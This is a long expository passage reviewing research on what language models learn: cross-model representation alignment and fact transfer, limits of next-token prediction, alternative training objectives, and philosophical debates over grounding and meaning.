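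*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for partial agreement between models. It assumes that data have a hidden hierarchy whose abstract levels are shared between languages, or between pictures and captions, while the lower levels are specific to each language or medium. The researchers created pairs of artificial languages in which every sentence was generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Both languages used the same rules for the upper branches but different rules and symbols for the lower ones, so they had no words in common.

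To predict the next token optimally, a model has to infer the hidden symbols from the bottom up and then work back down to the next word. As this would suggest, Doshi and colleagues found that sentences and their translations had the most similar neighbourhoods in the middle layers of the transformers they trained. This was true even for two transformers that had each seen only one of the languages, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. The similarity remained imperfect because a model needs the details of its own language to choose a word. The experiments used no pictures, so applying the result to images assumes that pictures and captions share abstract levels in the same way.

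### Moving a fact between language models

Two models can place the same items near each other and still use entirely different coordinates. Rotating a transformer's whole residual stream makes no difference to its behaviour, so training does little to favour any particular orientation. McCann (2026) found that separately trained copies of one architecture differ by what looks like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy was useless on another, but a single rotation matrix, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to transfer its dictionary.

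In November 2026 a Stanford team showed that a rotation also works between language models from different developers. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, gave one model, the recipient, the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They took another model's vector at the word "France", converted it, and put it in place of the recipient's own vector at "Germany". If the recipient answered "Paris", the transfer had succeeded. The conversion was

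ẑ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

Here z is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the donor's and the recipient's average vectors for many subjects, R is a rotation and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. To find R, write the donor's vectors, minus their average, as the columns of a matrix Z_A, and the recipient's vectors for the same subjects as the columns of Z_B. A standard decomposition gives

Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

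which is the rotation that brings the two sets of vectors closest together. (It may include a reflection, and if the models have different widths it maps between spaces of different sizes.) The scale s is the overall size of Z_B divided by that of Z_A. Fitting the map took fewer than 5,000 facts and no gradual training.

When two models have the same width, rotating and scaling one model's representations preserves all angles and relative distances, so it can't create a resemblance that isn't already there, as a more flexible map could. If countries and authors were arranged very differently in the two models, no rotation would make them fit.

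Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and they counted only facts that both models in a pair could recall. On subjects they had not used to fit the map, the median success rate was 41%, and every pair fell between 34% and 46%. Swapping in the recipient's own vector for "France" worked only 55% of the time, possibly because other parts of the recipient still carried information about Germany. The converted vector was about three quarters as effective as the real one. Random rotations, and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, never worked more than 2.2% of the time.

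More flexible maps rarely helped. A small trained network did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. Transferring a vector via a third model kept 99% of the accuracy of a direct transfer. Using only the 256 main dimensions of each model kept 74%, so a small part of the space holds much of what the models share.

A converted vector from another model recovered 18% of the facts that the recipient had in its weights but failed to recall. The controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the recipient forms a poor key for these facts and the donor supplies a better one. But the donor's vector for a country may already contain attributes such as its capital, so the donor could be supplying the answer as well.

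### What agreement between text models shows

Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, takes the Stanford result to mean that networks end up with the same neurons even when they train on images instead of text. But the experiment included no image models, and it moved whole vectors using a rotation that mixes their coordinates, so it didn't test whether individual neurons match. It also tested only factual recall, in models much smaller than the largest ones. The claim that text alone leads to the same representation as sight depends on the comparisons with image models, which show much weaker agreement.

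The Stanford result does show that the geometry of factual knowledge isn't peculiar to one model's random starting weights or one developer's design. This helps researchers because a structure they find in one model is likely to exist in others. The evidence is also stronger than a similarity score, which leaves open whether either model uses what they have in common, because the recipient gave the donor's answer.

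But the agreement doesn't show where the geometry came from. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, and co-occurrence patterns in text are enough to arrange the months in a circle. Two models that learn the same patterns should end up with similar arrangements whether or not the text is accurate. Both would presumably place Frodo near Sam and far from Sauron, and a rotation might well map a fact about Mordor from one model to the other. It would map a common web misconception just as easily.

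Agreement between models would be better evidence about the world if they were trained on separate texts, particularly texts in different languages. But those texts would still have people's beliefs and interests in common, as well as the world those people live in. Photographs depend less on beliefs and interests because light from the objects produces them, although people still choose what to photograph and upload. If an image model and a language model both place dogs closer to wolves than to buses, they have learned this from different kinds of data, so their agreement is better evidence about dogs than agreement between two language models would be. However, image models and language models hardly agree at all on the finer question of which of 15 million pictures belong next to each other.

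## What can next-token prediction fail to learn?

If two states of the world make every possible future text equally likely, a language model can't lower its loss by telling them apart.

### Differences that never reach the text

Suppose a lamp is either red or green and switches colour every third hour. Someone keeps a log of it, but each hour writes down only whether the colour has changed: unchanged, unchanged, changed, unchanged, unchanged, changed, and so on. To predict this log, a model has to keep track of where the lamp is in its three-hour cycle, but it never needs the colour. The lamp has six possible states (two colours at three points in the cycle), which form three pairs. The two states in a pair, s and s′, are predictively equivalent, because for every possible future text

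P(future text | s) = P(future text | s′)

Even a perfect predictor can treat two different states of the world as one if the same text follows from both. For example, a log might open with "The lamp is red" and then record each time the lamp switches between two colours, without naming the new colour. A model could work out the colour at any later hour, but it wouldn't need to unless the log mentioned colour again. If some logs ended by stating the colour, the model would have to count the changes to predict that ending.

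Real text is much richer than this log, but *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) argues that text can never fully determine the state of the world behind it, because many states can produce the same words. The paper also argues that more text alone may not help. How much a model misses this way depends on how much people don't write down.

A perfect predictor has to keep track of a difference even if it affects only later tokens, as with the sequences "10" and "01" earlier. But real models are imperfect and can fail to learn things that would lower their loss.

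### A shortcut that prevents planning

Next-token prediction can in principle handle any task whose answer is a sequence, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × …

A model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of the whole sequence right. Critics often reply that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87%. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that this reply still assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, and they present a simple task on which it fails to learn this.

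The task is to find a path through a star-shaped network of numbered points, in which several paths of equal length lead out from the centre. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path. For example, if the paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8 and the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The only hard part is choosing 5 over 3, which one can do by working backwards from the goal: 2 leads to 8, 5 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 5.

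Standard training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 2, it has already seen the 5, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 5. The same trick works for every later point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

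Once a model has learned the trick, the first choice is the only token it can still learn from. To predict that token correctly, the model must carry out every backward step internally, and training doesn't reward a partly correct procedure. If the model could try ten operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work, and the rest would be no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, on up to 200,000 of these graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random first step, most of the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

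When trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even small models trained from scratch learned the task, because each step was then a simple lookup. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the models had to predict the whole path from the prompt, worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), earlier work had shown that transformers of this kind can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

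Later results were better. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models only for the first step, which left no later tokens to exploit. A small transformer trained from scratch learned the task when the goal was three steps away, but not four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed at most five steps, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples in its prompt. These limits are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths. Models still failed without the shortcut, which suggests that the lack of credit for intermediate steps is enough to cause the failure.

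The limits are much higher if training makes the steps easier to discover. Small transformers that other researchers had trained on a mixture of short and long problems could look ahead at least 15 steps. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward steps learned to solve 20-step problems within 20 training updates.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without learning the rule behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The correct formula is

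F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where the m's are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When a simple model that knew the true masses, positions and velocities gave the answers instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model can predict the orbit almost as well without learning the mass. This might have made part of the failure unavoidable, but Vafa and colleagues included two force values from every test system in the further training, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search still didn't find Newton's law.

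A similar pattern appeared in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves. When researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructions were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. On new tasks, the models were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Such boards usually allow different moves later on, so a perfect predictor would have to distinguish them. Even so, the models had learned a lot about the board. A transformer trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% without that training.

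Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit result partly to how the data represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The embeddings started random, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it did only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four clumps.

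Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that the models learned to recover from small errors. When a model received 100 earlier positions as input, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), resembling Kepler's account of the planets. When it received only two positions, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well, which is closer to Newton's account.

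The Keplerian model predicted orbits better, so switching to forces would not have lowered its loss. However, these models no longer predicted tokens, and every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also relied only on probes, so they didn't show that the models used the force to make their predictions.

### The same picture from different networks

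*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output to see whether they also work the same way internally. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and a similar picture can show each neuron's activations.

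Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which pictures to "breed", until the networks drew things like skulls and butterflies. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to make other networks draw the same pictures. In the evolved butterfly network, the neurons had simple, mostly symmetrical patterns. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular and lacked the butterfly's symmetry, even though the final picture was nearly identical. Changing the weights of the evolved networks was also much more likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way than changing the weights of the trained ones.

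Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation in the trained networks. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept in several unconnected pieces, like a program with the same routine pasted into many files. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at applying what they know to unfamiliar material.

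The experiment shows that a network can score almost perfectly and still have disorganized internal representations. But each network learned to draw a single picture and none predicted tokens, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent has this flaw. The transformers studied by Shai and colleagues kept five hidden processes in separate subspaces, which is some evidence against the flaw in transformers.

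Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026). They add a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the activations of the first, and then train the first network both to do its task and to keep its activations easy to compress. A butterfly network trained this way had much more regular neurons. They also tested the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best settings, the transformer could solve new ones after about a twelfth as many training steps as without the method. These results suggest that gradient descent can produce tidier networks if the loss rewards them, but Sheppard and colleagues didn't test the method on language models.

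### What this means for large models

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial data, so they don't show that large language models fail in the same ways. A network trained only on four-step path problems has no easier cases to learn from, but a large body of text contains both easy and hard problems, often with worked solutions. Minimizing the loss can also require a model to learn structure that is never explicit in the text, as the belief-state experiments showed.

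Vafa and colleagues tested three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each one a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and none of the models followed Newton's law. They probably could have stated the law if asked, since their training data included plenty of physics. The test therefore shows that they failed to recognise where the law applied, but they may still have learned it.

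Post-training also changes what a model can do. It can teach a model to write out intermediate steps, which made the path-finding task easy. Models that began with next-token prediction have since settled open mathematical problems, so a flaw in the objective doesn't limit what the finished system can do. The flaw may still affect how much data and further training the system needs.

### Predicting more than the next token

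The most established alternative is multi-token prediction, which adds extra outputs for tokens further ahead:

loss = −ln p₁(next token) − ln p₂(the token after it) − …

Training a model to predict several tokens at once makes shortcuts like the Clever Hans cheat less useful, because the model has to predict later tokens without seeing the ones just before them. According to *AdaMTP* (2026), companies have adopted this method in large models to help them learn more from the same data and to encourage longer-range planning. The extra predictions can also speed up text generation.

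Results for multi-token prediction in smaller models are mixed. In *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025), a model the size of GPT-2 XL averaged 43.3% on nine tests when trained with next-token prediction and 42.5% when trained to predict four tokens. The paper's method, which predicts vectors representing whole chunks of text, reached 45.0%. *KORMo* (2025) also found that next-token prediction did better in a small model on tests of science questions, physical common sense and reading comprehension. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) attributes part of the problem to noise from the extra losses, which interferes more with learning as models grow, and proposes a way to remove it.

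Training a model to predict more than one token ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. The model learned only the links it had seen when trained with one-step prediction, but two-step prediction also strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. The benefit of predicting further ahead comes from the same tendency to make states with a shared future more similar. In transformers trained on random graphs, the average cosine similarity of states that led to the same token two steps later rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

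Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, keep next-token prediction but add a small network g, which predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Teoh and colleagues proved that if the model perfectly predicts the next token from hₜ, and g perfectly predicts the next vector from hₜ and that token, then hₜ must contain everything from the text so far that matters for predicting the rest. This is because one can read the next token's probabilities off hₜ, use g to update the vector once that token is known, and repeat until the end. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this in a transformer. They report that training on both predictions gave better results than next-token training in planning, reasoning and language modelling.

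Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) encode the visible part of an input and use it to predict a vector for the hidden part, rather than predicting tokens. This works well for images, but *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that the usual version is a poor fit for text. It minimises the squared distance to the correct vector, so its best prediction is the average of the plausible vectors. In a photograph of a brick wall, a missing patch is almost certainly more brick, so the average is a good prediction. But "She ordered a" could continue with "taxi" or "salad", and the average of those two vectors may represent neither. The network can then lower its loss by making the vectors for different words more alike, which destroys information. When Dinh and Vo trained a version on 100,000 sentences, it collapsed in this way with each of five random seeds, while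 a version trained on 100,000 images did not.

Mixed objectives avoid some of this. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA, which combines the two kinds of training, beat ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks, but it needs natural pairs, such as a piece of code and a description of it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that next-token prediction is itself a kind of JEPA that pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation, and that the softmax keeps it from collapsing. Because both halves come from the same document, the model also learns the author's wording and style. The paper gives a heuristic argument that this may be why language models need so much scale to match image models.

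*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, October 2026) shows that predicting a model's next vector well guarantees good token prediction only if the vectors contain the information needed to predict tokens. For example, a model whose vector never changes can predict its next vector perfectly, but can only guess tokens from their overall frequencies. Teoh and colleagues rule out this case by training the model to predict both vectors and tokens.

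Perfect token prediction doesn't guarantee accurate prediction of latent vectors either. The vectors may have a component that doesn't affect the unembedding's output, and this component can drift when a model feeds its predicted vectors back into itself, as some systems do to reason without writing. In Hong's example, the average squared error after eight steps is eight times the error after one step.

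Even when latent prediction works, a system may fail to use what it has learned. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied JEPA-based agents in a simulated pair of rooms. The agent with the most accurate one-step predictions reached only 26% of distant goals, although a probe could read its position from the vectors almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). Its planner measured progress by the distance between vectors, which stopped growing once the goal was far enough away. When Singh replaced this measure with a learned estimate of the steps remaining, without retraining the model itself, the agent reached 98% of the goals.

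None of these objectives removes predictive equivalence if the model still learns from the same text. Training a model to predict several entries in the lamp's log at once, or its own next vector, doesn't reward it for representing the lamp's colour. To learn the colour, the model would need another source, such as a photograph of the lamp or a log that sometimes mentions the colour.

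## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

If the lamp's log contained the sentence "The lamp is red", a model could learn to predict the word "red" at the right times. That would not settle whether the word meant anything when the model wrote it. Philosophers call the connection between words and what they refer to "grounding". Decades before ChatGPT, they were already debating whether computers could have it.

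The philosopher Hilary Putnam considered the many people who know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must mean beeches even in this person's speech. The case is a good test for the various answers, because an argument against meaning in language models shouldn't also imply that this person's words are meaningless.

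### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a program that answers questions in written Chinese as well as a native speaker does. His argument, as Harnad restates it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), has three premises:

1. If running this program were enough for a computer to understand Chinese, it would be enough for anyone else who ran it.
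2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could run it by hand in a closed room, following rules that mention only the shapes of the characters.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.

It follows that running the program isn't enough for the computer either.

Critics usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that a single neuron doesn't understand English either. Searle answered that the whole room, with all its rulebooks, doesn't understand Chinese, and that adding cameras and microphones would only give him more symbols to process. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) concludes more modestly that Searle has left us with the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

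Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way by relying on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible to learn a *first* language like this, because every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He proposed connecting some basic words to detectors for sensory features, such as those that distinguish a horse from a donkey. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions that use the basic ones.

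Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which pairs each expression in E with the communicative intents in I that people can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A corpus of text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that a system trained only to predict text can't learn the relation.

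In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without seeing what the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. The octopus can handle small talk, but when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, it can only offer vague praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

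This part of the argument is less convincing now. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that later models often answer such questions plausibly, so they discuss a version in which the islanders never notice the switch. Chat models aren't a clean test, because their post-training goes beyond text prediction. But if the octopus's replies can be as good as a person's, the argument has to rest on what the octopus lacks even when it replies well.

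The octopus can't pick out an elm when it sees one, but neither can the person in Putnam's example, so lacking this ability can't be enough to make a word meaningless. Harnad can answer that the person recognises trees and leaves, and so can understand "elm" through other words, whereas the octopus has no grounded words to start from. In the blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he says that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. He thinks blind people learn about colour from sighted people in this way, understanding the descriptions because they have grounded enough of the words in their own experience.

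### Meaning as a role among concepts

According to conceptual-role theories, the meaning of a word lies largely in its relations to other concepts, including the inferences it allows. Someone who knows what "and" means can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and windy", even though "and" doesn't refer to an object. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this sense. They also argued that we can tell whether a model does so only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training objective. If they are right, the circle of months and the hierarchy of animals in models' internal states are direct evidence about meaning.

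In the elm case, "elm" and "beech" play almost the same role for the person who can't tell the trees apart, so on this view they should have almost the same meaning. A model trained on enough botany would connect "elm" with lopsided leaves and Dutch elm disease, and "beech" with smooth grey bark. Oddly, the model would then have a better claim than the person to mean different things by the two words. A defender can accept this and say that the person only partly grasps both meanings, but that doesn't explain why "This is a beech" was false.

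Another of Putnam's thought experiments raises the same problem for people who know more. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences from "water". Putnam concluded that the word still refers to different liquids on the two planets. If he is right, conceptual role is at most part of meaning.

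### Words with a history

Externalists hold that a word's reference depends on things outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student named Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything. Luke's beliefs can't explain why he refers to Peano, because his only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better. He refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

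This approach easily explains the elm case. Someone who confuses elms with beeches uses words that the community has long applied to different species, and defers to experts about which is which. A language model gets the same words from the same community. If it writes that Dutch elm disease kills beeches, the statement can be false about beeches, just as Luke's was false about Peano. On this view, the mistake in the octopus argument is to treat text as mere form, when its words already have a history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and that its lack of experience doesn't settle the question. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

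*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that history isn't enough. According to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection, and reply that the intention can't require explicit thoughts about reference, since young children refer to things without such thoughts. But they accept that some implicit intention may be necessary, and leave open whether models have one.

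They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned English entirely from a text screen. Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is human and presumably has intentions, so the case is less helpful for judging a system whose intentions are in doubt.

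Even if the externalists are right, they haven't refuted Bender and Koller's main claim, which was that a model can't *learn* how words connect to the world. A word can have that connection even if its user knows nothing about it. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

### What could ground the vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a similar question about a model's internal states. They separate reference from four other things that people call grounding: links to sensory representations, links between words, shared understanding in a conversation, and links to a database. They propose two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying this information was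 useful.

The second condition is meant to explain how a state can be wrong. A heart's function is to pump blood because that is why hearts have survived, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Suppose a model has a direction for elms, and post-training rewards accurate answers about tree diseases. If the direction persists because it helps the model give them, its function is to track elms, and activating it for a beech is an error.

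A weakness of this argument is that the rewards often come from human raters or from models trained to imitate them. If the raters confuse elms with beeches, training will favour a state that tracks the raters' opinions. Rewards that depend on real outcomes, such as whether a program runs, avoid this problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining, where success depends only on predicting tokens. They argue that it is efficient for a model to represent situations themselves, because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. Their best example is a model trained on lists of Othello moves, whose internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. But the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, and no text about elms determines its subject nearly as fully. Other Othello models often confused boards that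 allowed the same next moves, which suggests that they were partly tracking the allowed moves rather than the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Searle that adding cameras wouldn't help. They imagine a model trained to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it too would only be predicting data that people had produced. Searle took this as a sign that no program could understand, whereas they conclude that sensory input was never the crucial ingredient. They argue that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't ground the model either, but that training it on whether the robot's actions succeed could help.

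Harnad rejects all this in *Vector Grounding?*. He argues that connecting words to things requires the ability to recognise and handle those things in the world, which a robot could have but a text-only model can't. He also regards vectors as just more symbols that a computer manipulates by their shape. That description fits vectors less well than words in a dictionary, because the shape of the word "elm" has nothing to do with elms, whereas the position of its vector depends on how people write about them. Still, a vector's position relative to other vectors doesn't by itself connect any of them to a tree.

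Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a different line, arguing that language models bypass the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. Botanists looked at elms and described their leaves, a model learned from the descriptions, and a reader who knows what leaves are can interpret its answer. For a person in situation h, an answer is sound if

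P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims the reader takes from the model's output, and the right side is the set that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human sources. A hallucination is any claim in the first set but not the second, even if it is true. An answer can also be sound but false if the sources are wrong.

The framework describes how models depend on people, but it assumes part of its conclusion. It defines the step from output to meaning as the reader's interpretation, and gives only humans a direct link from experience to the world. So it can't independently show that the output has no meaning of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the dependence but deny that it matters so much. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet their words refer to it. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière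 add that people depend on others for only some of what they know, while text-only models depend on people for everything, a difference they call substantial.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) combines elements of both positions. It holds that grounding comes from people's interactions with the world, but that training turns the traces these interactions leave in language into stable structures that affect what a model writes.

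### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz ask what a model would need in order to understand something. They think understanding consists mainly in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. The last column applies these tiers to trees.

| Tier | What the model needs | Evidence it would take | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that unites different descriptions of a thing | The feature responds to all of them, responds strongly to nothing else, and affects the output | A feature for "elm", "Ulmus" and the French "orme" that stays quiet for beeches |
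| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts and change when the facts do | Changing a link, or describing a change in the text, alters related answers | A link between elms and Dutch elm disease |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that produces many facts | The mechanism gives correct answers in new cases without looking them up | Working out from climate and soil where a tree could grow |

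The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet meets the requirements of the first tier fairly well. It responded to the bridge across languages and in pictures, and it reached its highest values only for the bridge, though other landmarks could activate it weakly. The clearest examples of the top tier come from small networks that learn arithmetic. When some of these networks finally generalise beyond memorised examples, measures of their internal complexity fall, as if a procedure had replaced a collection of separate answers.

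Beckmann and Queloz stress that a large model can use such a procedure alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts, so whether it understands something may vary from one question to the next. Either reference or understanding can also be present without the other. The person who confuses elms with beeches refers to both, but would not reach even the first tier of understanding of the difference between them. If Harnad is right, a model could reach that tier and still not mean anything by either word.

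### What research inside models could settle

Many theories of representation make testable claims. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect five conditions from such theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. For the first condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite probes that read the state of each square from an Othello model with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers can test the second by changing the internal states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

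The selection condition needs a different kind of experiment, because examining a finished model doesn't show why training kept a particular state. Researchers could train two copies of a model to identify trees from written descriptions, rewarding one for naming the correct species and the other for matching raters who make a consistent mistake. Comparing their internal states would show whether the "elm" direction tracks actual elms or what the raters call elms. Researchers could also look for something like Kripke's deferential intention, such as a state that represents how experts use a word and controls how the model uses it. Philosophers would still have to agree that such a state counts as an intention.

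Other disagreements would remain even if researchers understood every weight in a model. Suppose that people on Earth and Twin Earth wrote exactly the same texts, and that engineers on both planets trained the same model on them in the same way. The two models would be identical. An externalist could say that "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, while a strict conceptual-role theorist would say that it means the same in both. The two theorists would agree about everything inside the models and disagree only about what "meaning" is. Much of Harnad's dispute with Coelho Mollo and Millière is of the same kind. They agree that text-only models can't recognise an elm by sight, but disagree about whether this matters.

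Researchers can more easily investigate *what* a model's states represent, if they represent anything. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. For example, a direction that researchers have labelled "elm" might respond to any tree that people write about as lost to disease. Researchers could test this with a text about the American chestnut, which a fungus nearly wiped out in the twentieth century.

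## How much perceptual, bodily and practical knowledge can be recovered from text?

A text-only model has never seen or touched an elm, but it has learned from text written by many people who have. So it may know a good deal about how things look, taste and feel, and even how to handle them. Researchers can measure how much it knows without first deciding whether its words mean anything.

### Colour without sight

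In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' vectors for colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched significantly better than chance, and warm colours fitted better than cool ones. In 2023 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of pitches, loudness levels, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres from written descriptions alone. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six areas. The researchers used these judgements to reconstruct the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

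Word statistics could explain much of this. Seasonal words are enough to arrange the months in a circle, and words for sunsets, fruit and blood could similarly place orange near red.

People who were born blind also learn about colour mostly from others. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott describes studies since the 1980s in which their judgements of colour similarity were often close to sighted people's, though they varied more. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various things usually are, and how likely two examples of the same thing are to share a colour. Sighted people agreed more with each other about specific colours. But both groups understood equally well that two bananas or two fire engines probably match, while two pairs of trousers may not, and they gave similar reasons. Some blind participants thought that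 polar bears were black to absorb heat, which is a sensible explanation, although only the skin is black and not the fur.

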